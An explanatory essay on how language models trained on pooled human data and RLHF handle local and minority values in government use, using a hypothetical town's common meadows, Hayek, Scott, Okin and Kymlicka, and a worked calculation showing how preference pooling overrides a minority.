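# How AI trained on aggregated human data can respond to local needs and cultural diversity in governance

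## Where aggregated data enters AI and where AI enters government

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text after training on the pooled writing of very many people. Most are trained further on people's judgments of which answers are better. Public bodies have taken them up quickly. More than 40% of public-sector employees in the United States used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to figures in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*. The same few models answer questions in places that differ a good deal from one another and from the places that produced most of the training data. It is an open question how well they can serve people whose circumstances or values differ from those of the majority in the data.

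In a hypothetical town, the surrounding meadows are common land by long custom. Any household may graze animals there, nobody may fence off a piece, and a yearly meeting settles disputes. The national land register, however, lists the meadows as ordinary parcels with individual owners, some of them long dead. A resident asks the chatbot on the town's website whether she may fence off the strip of meadow behind her house and rent it out.

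Local governments are already using or testing chatbots much like the town's. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) describes Mari, a public assistant that Maricopa County, Arizona, launched in June 2026. Mari looks up official text and map data and composes an answer from what it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The Canadian city of Kamloops has been testing a prototype even closer to the town's chatbot. According to Castanet's *City of Kamloops testing AI tools that would scour documents, provide information*, it would match a plain-language question about zoning or permits to the right bylaw and cite the section.

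### What a model takes from pooled text

Training begins with pretraining. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next word or word fragment, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right prediction a little more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, many facts, and whatever the writers of the text usually took for granted. If most writers on fencing land assume an owner with a deed, the model will tend to answer the resident as though she were one.

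*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes where the training text comes from. Most developers use a web crawl that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots, and they commonly add digitised books and computer code. Common Crawl leans heavily towards English and is not a random sample of the web or of humanity. An active minority of users writes most of what is online, and people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries are over-represented among them. Many of these writers do not know that they contributed to a model.

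Developers then choose what to keep. To build one widely used collection, CCNet, researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia in each target language and discarded web pages to which it assigned too low a probability, which left text that reads like Wikipedia. Ziems and colleagues point out that such a filter also removes minority dialects and languages with little text online, either because the language detector misidentifies them or because the small model had too little text to learn from. If the town's meeting keeps its minutes in dialect and somebody has put them on the web, this step would probably remove them without anyone making a decision about the town.

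After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on pairs of requests and good responses. These pairs come from narrower sources than the pretraining data. A single organisation usually assembles them, and more than half of the organisations that develop models are from the United States or China. Few organisations write all their pairs from scratch. Many use templates to convert existing test questions, and some generate text with another model. Stanford researchers, for example, trained Alpaca on instructions generated by GPT-3.5.

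### Comparisons and the reward model

Developers next use people's judgments of answers to train the chatbot, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a question with two or more answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives an answer to a question a single score predicting how much people would like it. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kind that score well. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the fine-tuned version it started as.

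RLHF is a form of preference aggregation, which means any rule that turns many people's judgments into one ranking, score or decision. Elections and average restaurant ratings are other examples. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that RLHF usually assumes one stable preference behind all the raters' choices and treats disagreement between raters as noise.

Suppose raters compare two replies to the resident. One tells her to check her deed and apply for a permit, and the other tells her to discuss the fence at the town meeting first. Most raters have never lived near common land and pick the first. Training treats the few votes for the second as noise, although those raters may come from places where the second reply is right. Because the resident's question did not mention any custom, the reward model cannot distinguish her from anyone else who asks about a fence.

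The pool of raters can be small. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University used 28 internal annotators for its PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trained a small group of contractors for an early dataset. A larger pool can still be skewed. The volunteer project OpenAssistant drew more than 13,000 contributors in 35 languages, but 89.1% of its annotators were men, with a median age of 26. Some developers now recruit to counter this skew. Meta, for example, gathered preferences from 15,000 people in five countries.

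Developers who hire raters also decide what counts as a good judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers compared candidates' rankings with their own, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement, and graded candidates' replies to sensitive requests. Raters selected this way apply the developers' judgment to more examples than the developers could label themselves, so it would be a mistake to treat their choices as the public's views. For other models, outsiders can't check how raters were chosen. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, examined Google's 2023 and 2024 reports on its Gemini models. It found a statement that Google considers diversity of age, gender presentation, race and ethnicity for "certain" data work, but no indication of whether that includes preference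 data and no figure for how much preference data Google collected.

Whether a pool is representative depends on the reference population, the people whose judgments set the standard. A pool that mirrors the national census is representative if the reference population is the country's adults, but not if it is the residents of one town, because the pool may well include none of them.

The picks may not even record preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often respond without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot, and that this is common on the questions of value that matter most. In the data the paper examines, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A city-dweller paid to compare two answers about grazing rights may never have thought about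 the subject, so support for the deed-and-permit reply could be much weaker than the count of picks suggests.

### Principles in place of some comparisons

Human comparisons take a lot of labour, and developers have replaced some of them with written principles. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, the model judges its own answer against a constitution (a written list of principles used to train the model) and rewrites the answer to fit. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Claude also uses its constitution to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses. These rankings serve the same purpose as human raters' choices.

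The human input at this stage is a text written by few people. Anthropic (2023) described its constitution of that year as the work of its own employees. That version listed standalone principles, while the 2026 version explains its reasons at length. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, together with several Claude models and "many other contributors". Outsiders also give advice, which Anthropic is free to leave out. The company asked external experts for comments on the draft, and its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes meetings with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes "might inform" later versions.

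Ziems and colleagues object that this moves decisions from the many people who supply data to a central authority, namely the model that judges and whoever instructs it. They add that Anthropic's first constitution drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose individualist, rights-based reasoning may not represent other moral traditions. The objection has force, though perhaps less than expected for land. Article 17 of the Declaration covers property owned jointly as well as alone, so a careful drafter could have used it to account for the meadows. Written principles also have a clear advantage over picks, because the town clerk can read a published constitution and protest against a sentence in it, which she can't do with a hundred thousand anonymous comparisons.

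### What the town can change

This training leaves the model with default behaviour, which is what it does when nobody has told it whose values or which local rules to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes who can change these defaults. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, an "operator" who builds a service on the model can adjust the defaults within those bounds, and users can adjust them further as far as the operator allows. In the example, the town is the operator, so it could write into the chatbot's standing instructions that the meadows are common land and that questions about fences go to the yearly meeting.

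Somebody at the town hall first has to notice that the default is wrong. Looking answers up in official documents, as Mari does, won't necessarily reveal the error. Quinlan reports that Maricopa County restricts Mari to official county data. That is surely the right policy for property taxes or flood zones, but the town's official data is the land register, which doesn't record the custom. A chatbot restricted to the register would give the wrong answer and cite the register as its source.

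### Needs, values and practices

"Local" can refer to several things, and each calls for its own response. A local need is a fact about people's circumstances. For example, the lower meadow floods in spring, and anyone who asks about building a shed there should be told. Better information meets a need like this, and pooling what people know can supply it. Researchers speak of collective intelligence when a group combines its members' knowledge, or reasons together, to find out or solve something they could not manage separately. *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence* (Riedl, De Cremer and colleagues, 2025) describes a research programme that would gather scattered information and make sense of it, then use the result to support people in their particular situations. The herders' reports of high water could go into a shared map, and each household could get a warning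 about its own field. Gathering information is routine in data science, while the programme's researchers regard applying the pooled information to individual cases as the newer part.

A local value is a judgment of what matters that people in a place widely share, such as the view that land should feed those who live beside it and should not be for sale. More data won't settle a disagreement over values, because the disagreement isn't about facts. Somebody has to decide whose judgment governs. A minority value is one that only a smaller part of a population holds, so whether a value is a minority one depends on which population one counts. Most people at the town's yearly meeting hold a view of land that is a minority value in the country. The resident with the fence may hold a minority value even within the town.

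Cultural practices are the things people do by custom, such as holding the meeting and taking the herds up in a certain order in summer. A chatbot needs to describe these correctly, and the people who keep them are best placed to say how they work and whether they belong in a public database at all. Contributors from the UN Development Programme, writing in the collection by Riedl and colleagues, note that local knowledge may not fit data formats and that decision-makers underuse it. People can follow a practice without sharing the value behind it, so a newcomer who would rather own her strip of meadow outright still needs to know when the meeting is.

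Confusing the value with the need leads to unsuitable responses. A town hall that treats the value as a need will commission another survey of the meadows. Whether the lower field floods is a factual question, but a chatbot that treats it as a matter of values will answer with a range of perspectives.

### Two meanings of governance

In writing about AI, governance can mean the use of AI in public decisions, as in Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people. In December 2025 its city manager, Lee Spell, wanted rules for data centres. He found regulations that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, which includes about a tenth of Atlanta, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the city council passed the ordinance 3–0. The news outlet Transformer found that the chatbot had written and edited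 most of it, including the standards for water and noise. A rule from a much larger place can suit a small city, but someone needs to check that it does. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that she sees public employees using such output without reviewing it or adapting it to their local context.

Governance can also mean deciding how AI itself behaves. OpenAI does this through its Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". To inform the defaults in that document, OpenAI collected views from over 1,000 people around the world and turned them into guidelines. In many cases the participants' preferences already matched the text. Where they didn't, OpenAI made changes only after internal review.

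The town council governs with AI once its chatbot goes online, but it has almost no part in governing AI itself, unless a resident happened to be among OpenAI's thousand participants. The resident who asked about her fence depends on both the council's use of AI and the governance of AI, because wherever the council has given no instruction of its own, the chatbot on the town's website gives her the developer's default under the town's name.

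## The case for local decisions and its limits

The town council could keep the developer's defaults. A company that has trained a model on trillions of words presumably knows more about land law and farming than a few councillors, who also have other work. Economists had a similar debate in the first half of the twentieth century about whether one central authority could plan a whole economy. The best-known argument for leaving decisions to local people comes from that debate.

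### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that advocates of planning had misdescribed their problem. Nobody has all the facts about what people want and what means are available. Separate people hold scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces of that knowledge. If one mind had all of it, finding the best use of resources would be an exercise in logic.

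Hayek conceded that a panel of experts might well have the best scientific knowledge. He was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and most of his examples are commercial. A shipper makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, and someone in a factory notices an idle machine. Almost everyone knows something useful of this kind that others don't, and others benefit from it only if the person who knows it makes the decision or willingly helps to make it.

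Hayek gave two reasons why these people cannot simply report what they know to the centre. First, circumstances keep changing, so businesses run on small adjustments that people make each day in light of things nobody knew the day before. Second, a central office would need the reports as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. A national total for grazing land counts the town's lower meadow, which floods, together with the upper one, which doesn't. A herder deciding where to put the cattle in April needs to know that difference, and the total leaves it out.

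Decisions should therefore go to the "man on the spot", but Hayek thought this was only part of the answer, because that man doesn't know what is happening elsewhere. Prices help him adjust to events he doesn't know about. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and people who use it economise without learning why.

Prices can do this only for things that people buy and sell. The meadows have no price because nobody may sell them, and no price could reflect the conviction that they should never be for sale. Hayek's argument is a good reason to let the herders decide about grazing, but it does not follow that the town needs a market in grazing rights.

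### How a simplified map changes the land

The political scientist James C. Scott reached a related conclusion from the history of government in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). States have to tax and conscript people their officials have never met, so officials impose permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. Scott calls this making society "legible", meaning that a stranger in an office can read it.

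Scott's main example about land is an imaginary village based on his reading and fieldwork in Southeast Asia. Families farm their own parcels in the main season, and the village redistributes the parcels every seven years according to family size. After the harvest, the fields become common land where anyone may graze animals. When a storm fells a tree, the trunk goes to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbours, and any poorer villager may take the leaves and twigs. The villagers renegotiate many of these rules in bad years.

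Even a lawmaker who wanted only to respect these customs would struggle to write them down. The code would need a great many sub-clauses, would freeze arrangements that people keep adjusting, and would not work in the next village. Instead, states mostly recorded one owner for each parcel. Scott compares such records to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official. Unlike an ordinary map, a land register has the force of law, so over time landholding comes to match what the register describes.

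Scott's essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), describes how foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony measured forests purely as saleable timber, then planted new ones to suit the measurements, with a single species of the same age in straight rows. These forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century. Then they used up the soil that the old forest had built, and growth fell steeply.

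The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) pointed out that Hayek's planners fail because they can't know enough, whereas Scott's often succeed by reshaping society until they know what they need for their purposes. The town has more to fear from Scott's planners. A chatbot that treats every meadow as a private parcel might be wrong at first but become right over twenty years, once enough residents have followed its advice and applied for permits.

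Scott regarded legibility as an ordinary tool of government, as necessary for poor relief and public health as for oppression. In his view, it led to catastrophes such as Soviet collectivisation only when combined with an overconfident faith in rational design, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. A small democratic town that uses a chatbot is far from meeting those conditions, and the more realistic danger there is the gradual loss of a custom.

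Scott also refused to conclude that markets should replace the state. The economist Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, placed the book in the same tradition of argument against central planning as Hayek's, but Scott had written that large firms simplify just as heavily as states, and that their simplifications must also be profitable. This matters here because a private company sets the chatbot's defaults.

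### What a model can and can't take in

Hayek's point about statistics applies less strongly to a language model than it did to a planning ministry. A ministry had to reduce a region to a table of figures, whereas a model can process the minutes of every town meeting and thirty years of letters about flooding, then answer a question about a particular meadow. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) observe in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that machine learning in general discards far less information than paper bureaucracy did. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and a viewer's next choices can change where they are placed.

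Much local knowledge, however, is never written down. A herder who can tell from the feel of the ground whether it will bear cattle may be unable to explain how. Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for know-how that comes only from practice. His evidence for its importance is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers follow the written rules exactly and production almost stops, because production depends on improvisations that nobody could write down.

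Some knowledge has been put into words but changes faster than the records. If people at last year's meeting voted by a show of hands to move a grazing boundary and the secretary hasn't typed up the minutes, connecting the chatbot to the town's files won't give it the new boundary. Writing more things down also has drawbacks, which some researchers call a legibility trap.

People also withhold information. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of economic rules designed with machine learning, starts from the standard assumption that preferences are private and that people disclose them strategically. Scott attributes the failure of Florence's census of 1427 largely to foot-dragging by Tuscans who knew it was for taxation. Herders who suspect a new tax will under-report their animals to a chatbot just as they would to an inspector.

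These obstacles are not permanent. A system that telephoned the herders each spring and asked about the ground could collect a good deal of information that no register has held, but only if the herders picked up the phone and answered honestly. Hayek's claim that a centre cannot gather local knowledge now looks too strong, but he is still right that it needs the active help of the people who have it.

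Like Hayek's price, a reward model's score condenses many people's judgments into one number. A price can move when somebody on the spot buys or sells, but the score stays where the developer's training left it when the resident acts on what she knows about the meadow. Farrell and Fourcade describe similar defences of search engines as neutral processors of scattered knowledge, and answer that a company chooses what its algorithm maximises.

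### Categories that nobody can see

Farrell and Fourcade worry more about people losing the ability to object than about lost detail. People who know how an institution classifies them can respond, even if their response sometimes hurts them. French peasants knew that the state taxed houses by their doors and windows, so they built houses with fewer of them, and their health suffered for generations.

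The paper's main example is credit in the United States. Lenders once marked off poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods as bad risks, a practice known as redlining, and anyone who looked at the map could see it. After the law forbade such categories, lenders turned to scores for individuals. Some later systems have used signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Racial disparities can persist under such scores, but rejected applicants cannot easily find others rejected for the same reason, which makes it harder for them to organise.

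A bad chatbot answer is similarly private, so a resident may never learn that the neighbours got the same one. Farrell and Fourcade argue from cases and do not measure how often this happens. In *High-Tech Modernism*, a reply to their essay, Janeway (2023) remarks that their account seems designed for advanced and more or less liberal economies. The town can also cheaply remove part of the problem by publishing the standing instructions it gives the chatbot, although these would not reveal what the model learned in training.

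### A rule that won the vote

If affected people have too little say, developers could train a system directly on their votes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind and three British universities tried this with an online investment game. They tested whether a machine could design a way of sharing money that a majority of players would choose.

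Four people play for ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins, called an endowment, and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule pays it back to the players. In the unequal versions, one "head" player receives 10 coins a round and three "tail" players receive fewer. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything. But if the rule splits the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin they contribute (1.6 divided by 4), so each player earns more by keeping their coins and taking a share of what the others contribute.

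The researchers started with three familiar rules. Suppose the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each tail player puts in both of their coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, which the rules divide as follows.

| Rule | What a player receives | Head player | Each tail player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | An equal share of the fund | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 × the player's own contribution | 8.0 | 3.2 |
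| Liberal egalitarian | A share in proportion to contribution ÷ endowment | 2.5 | 5.0 |

In the first experiment, 756 people played under these rules. Head players contributed less and less under the strict egalitarian rule and more and more under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players in the unequal games quickly learned to contribute, but head players' contributions stayed flat, probably because a head player who puts in 5 coins gets back half of them.

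The researchers then trained neural networks to imitate how these people had played and voted. Another network proposed payout rules to these virtual players, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to win more of their votes. The team tried the resulting rule on new groups of people, added the new data to the models of players, and repeated the process. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the final version pays players according to the share of their own endowment they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

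To find the strongest competing rule, the team also blended the three familiar rules into a continuous range. One setting controls how much a payout depends on the player's own contribution versus other people's, and another controls whether contributions are measured in coins or as a share of endowment. In a tournament among virtual players, the liberal egalitarian rule beat every other rule in the range.

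In the main experiment, 2,508 people played under the learned rule and one of the familiar rules, then voted on which to use in a further round for money. The learned rule won 513 of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 450 of 740 against the libertarian rule, and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, however, its share of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule was 47.4%, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from a tie.

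The team trained a second rule on virtual players who only maximised their own coins. In unequal games, this rule paid mostly the three tail players and neglected the head player, a minority of one. Head players soon stopped contributing, and the fund shrank for everyone. Real players preferred the rule trained on human behaviour by 421 votes to 315, even though the second rule favoured three of the four voters in unequal games.

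The head player was safe from complete neglect because the others needed those 10 coins. A majority vote gives no such protection to a minority that has nothing the majority needs. In the town, this could be an old man who keeps no animals but crosses the meadow to reach his house. A vote count also leaves out how much each person stands to lose and whether anyone had a right to what the rule takes away.

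The game is narrow in other ways. Its reference population was people who signed up to play for money, and only coins were at stake, whereas the quarrel over the meadows is partly about whether land should be a source of payouts at all. The players also voted on rules that others had designed. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier experiment, acknowledge that communities often develop their own norms for grazing, fishing and irrigation.

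### When the locality should not decide alone

Some local decisions affect people elsewhere who have no vote on them. If the town drains its upper meadow, the village downstream may flood, but the villagers can't vote at the town's meeting. Kingsland's ordinance on data centres raises the same problem if neighbouring towns draw on the same water.

Outsiders sometimes need a common system too. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound describes a road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Each name tells local people where the road goes. But several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an injured driver who needs an ambulance is better off giving the state's name, Route 77. In replies to the essay, DeLong argued that a state can't protect people it can't see, and the economist Donald Boudreaux argued that standardised information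 helps strangers trade and exchange ideas over long distances.

Shared systems are also cheaper. Farrell and Fourcade note that platform companies spend very little to serve one more user once revenue covers their fixed costs. A town of a few thousand people can afford to adjust a shared model but could hardly afford to train a comparable one from scratch. That is true even if Chatham House, a London policy institute, is right that community-run models are likely to do better on local questions.

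The hardest objection to local decisions is that some people in a locality hold power over others. In early modern Europe, a lord could raise his rents by a quarter by insisting that peasants pay in heaped bushels of grain instead of the level ones custom allowed. Before the French Revolution, commoners' lists of grievances asked for the same measures everywhere. Under a harsher custom, Scott's village stops feeding women who have married in and have not yet had children during a severe famine, and expects them to go back where they came from. These women are an internal minority, meaning a minority within a local or cultural group that the group's own majority may overrule.

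The philosopher Susan Moller Okin focused on this problem in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* She argued that people who defend special rights for cultural groups tend to treat each group's members as if they all had the same interests, and pay too little attention to home life, where much of a culture's control over women takes place. Rights granted to the group can then strengthen the men who speak for it. Okin wanted the less powerful members, especially young women, to take part in any negotiation over such rights. She did not think older women could always speak for younger ones, since some had come to help enforce the existing order.

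In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka distinguished "external protections" from "internal restrictions." External protections shield a group from decisions by the larger society, for instance by preventing outsiders from buying up its land. Internal restrictions limit the group's own members, for instance by punishing them for giving up its religion. Kymlicka defended external protections where they make relations between groups fairer, and rejected internal restrictions that take away members' basic liberties.

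The council could sort the chatbot's instructions this way. Telling it that the meadows are common land helps protect the town from outside buyers, but it would be a bad internal restriction to stop it from mentioning that residents can challenge the meeting's decisions in a national court.

The ban on fences falls between the two, because it stops both the investor and the resident. Kymlicka discussed a similar case. Indigenous communities that hold land in common protect it from outsiders, but their members find it harder to borrow because they can't offer the land as security. He treated this as a real drawback that can be worth accepting. Okin responded to the distinction by arguing that the worst restrictions are often informal and happen within families. A council would not find such restrictions by checking every line of its instructions.

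### Many values and a fair choice

People can respect local values without accepting relativism, the view that a moral judgment is right or wrong only by the standards of some culture. Value pluralism, a different view, holds that there are many genuine goods, such as liberty, equality and loyalty to a place, that they can conflict, and that no single scale settles every conflict. Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher most closely associated with pluralism, denied that he was a relativist.

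Relativists and pluralists can judge the famine custom differently. A relativist has to accept that it is right by the village's standards and that there are no further standards to judge it by. A pluralist can hold that common and private ownership are both decent ways to manage land, but that turning hungry women away during a famine is wrong. Relativism also gives little guidance to a chatbot whose user belongs to a town, a country and perhaps a church with conflicting standards. Pluralism is the better basis for local decisions because it justifies variety without excusing everything a locality does.

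The case for local decisions doesn't settle who should choose the principles for a model that serves many places. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, proposed that developers look for principles that people with different beliefs could endorse because the process of choosing them was fair, rather than for the one true morality. He considered several ways to do this. One is to look for overlap among moral traditions, with human rights as a candidate. Another is to use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. A third is to combine people's actual views by voting or discussion.

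People who didn't know whether they would be herders, newcomers or the old man with no animals might well choose to keep the meadows common and also guarantee a right of way and an appeal. A simple vote at the meeting would not ensure all of this. But people disagree about fair procedures as well as about outcomes. Herders could reasonably ask why strangers should help choose the principles for their land, and different procedures may produce different principles.

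People who agree on a principle may still understand its words differently. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand. They asked each expert to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy from within their own cultural context. The experts did not reject these values, but they defined them differently from the usual international guidelines. They tended to understand fairness as access and representation, and one said that a system people can't reach can't be called fair. They linked transparency to trust. In one account, farmers became uneasy about sharing their data after they asked how a system knew whether it would rain and nobody could explain.

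Privacy differed most clearly. Participants described it as something that families and communities hold jointly and negotiate through relationships, and one complained that privacy law recognises only the individual. A consent button works badly on this understanding, because if the resident pastes her family's correspondence about the meadow into the chatbot, only she has agreed to share it.

The study is small, and its authors say that the participants do not represent their cultures. The researchers identified 62 suitable people and interviewed 14, all experts. The paper also credits a remark about Māori families to a participant listed under Bangladesh, so it is unclear whether a Māori person made it. The interviews are good evidence that informed people can agree on the word "privacy" and mean different things by it, but weak evidence about what any culture as a whole believes.

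Collective privacy also brings back Okin's problem. Although it can protect a family from a company that wants its data, it can equally give a father a reason to read his daughter's questions to the chatbot, including any about how to leave.

### Three tests for a remedy

These arguments suggest three tests for any proposal to make AI more responsive to local and minority values.

A remedy should enable the chatbot to learn local facts. When the yearly meeting moves a boundary, the chatbot's answers should change soon afterwards, even if nobody has updated the national register. A remedy also needs a way to reach people whose knowledge is not in writing, and must give them a reason to share it.

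Residents affected by an AI system have power over it when they can correct an answer, alter a rule or refuse the system, and when somebody has to act on what they decide. Answering a survey is not enough. OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec, for example, gathered people's views but left every change to the company's own review.

A remedy should also protect minorities within the community. The resident who wants her fence may deserve to lose at the meeting, but the chatbot should still tell her what her legal rights are and how to appeal, and the meeting should not be able to block that information. Giving the meeting full control of the chatbot would do well on local facts and on power, but it would leave her worse off than the developer's default did.

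## How averaging preferences can override a minority

The default behaviour the town inherits is partly calculated from many raters' choices. For the resident's question about the fence, let x be the deed-and-permit reply and y the town-meeting reply. Suppose that 80% of raters live in Region A, where nearly all land is privately owned, and prefer x to y 65% of the time. The other 20% live in Region B, where common land is usual, and prefer y 95% of the time.

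### From picks to a trained model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score, r, and the scores determine how likely a rater is to pick x over y:

P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))]

How often raters pick each answer depends only on the gap between the scores. With a gap of 0, they pick each answer half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time. The gap can also be calculated from raters' choices, since it equals the natural logarithm of the odds of picking x (the "log-odds").

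Developers fit the reward model by choosing the scores that make the recorded picks as likely as possible. They pool everyone's picks and give the reward model no information about each rater's region. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best fit then matches an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. For the fence, that average is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.53, so raters as a whole pick x 53% of the time. This gives x a lead of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, in the reward model's scores.

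Training then adjusts the chatbot to maximise

(average score of its answers) − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term penalizes drift from the starting model. It multiplies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, by a weight λ. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model gives x and y equally often and λ is 0.05, the odds of x over y become exp(0.12/0.05), or about 11 to 1. The trained model therefore gives x about 92% of the time.

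Pooling gives x a narrow lead even though Region B is almost unanimous for y, and training then turns that lead into a nearly uniform answer. With a λ of 1, the model would have kept the 53–47 split. Region B's raters can't solve the problem by agreeing more. Even if all of them picked y every time, the pool would still favour x by 52 to 48, and the trained model would give x 83% of the time.

Some developers make the problem worse by collecting several picks for each pair of answers and keeping only the majority's choice. If five raters drawn at random from the pool judge each pair, most of them pick x about 56% of the time, and the trained model gives x about 99% of the time. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, fine-tuned a model directly, without a reward model, on Indonesian questions about values, each answered by five citizens. Accuracy was 65.1%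 when they trained on the majority's answer and 68.9% when they trained on all five votes. The gain was modest and came from one small experiment with 366 training questions, but it required no new data.

### How much each side cares

The pooled figure of 53% measures how often people pick x, but not so much how strongly they care. Taken separately, Region A's picks give x a lead of 0.62, and Region B's give y a lead of 2.94. Weighted by the regions' shares, x's average lead is 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94, or about −0.09, which favours y. A model trained on this average with the same penalty would give x only about 13% of the time.

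The two averages differ because a percentage can't go above 100. As a group's preference gets stronger, its log-odds keep growing, but its percentage levels off near 100. Averaging percentages therefore gives strong preferences less weight than averaging log-odds does.

To conclude that y is better for people overall, we have to assume that strength of preference is comparable between people, so that a gap of 1 in Region A represents as much benefit or harm as a gap of 1 in Region B. The picks can't confirm this. Region A's 65% might come from people who each waver between the answers, in which case 0.62 could reflect a mild preference. Or 65% of people might be firmly for x and 35% firmly for y, in which case 0.62 measures how divided the region is, not how much anyone cares. Similarly, Region B's raters may pick y out of a shared habit they would happily give up.

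The verdict is also fragile. If Region B preferred y 90% of the time instead of 95%, the weighted mean would favour x.

Sometimes there is good evidence beyond the preference data that a minority has more at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little reading, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

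Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not necessarily help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, no fixed procedure can always use such comparisons to rank answers correctly by average welfare. They also show that pooling gets the ranking right when people's individual departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, because the departures then cancel out. This condition may roughly hold for a question about how to format a letter, but it is unlikely to hold for the fence, where one reply suits nearly everyone in one region and hardly anyone in the other.

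### Pooled training as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two possible answers, pooled training ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average share of picks it wins against each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

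Suppose developers add a third reply, z, which tells the resident to ask her neighbours informally. Now 60% of raters rank the replies x, y, z and 40% rank them y, z, x. The deed-and-permit reply (x) beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 60%. The town-meeting reply (y) wins 40% of picks against x and all of them against z, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores y highest, although a majority prefers x to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda has long been known to sometimes pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head.

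If raters compared only x and y, x would win. Adding z makes y win, this time in the minority's favour, even though nobody prefers z to y. Whoever chooses which replies the raters see therefore has some control over the result, and raters unfamiliar with the Borda count have no reason to suspect this.

Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants y to win can mark x as worse than every other reply, even ones they think are terrible, to lower x's average. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this weakness of the Borda count also applies to RLHF.

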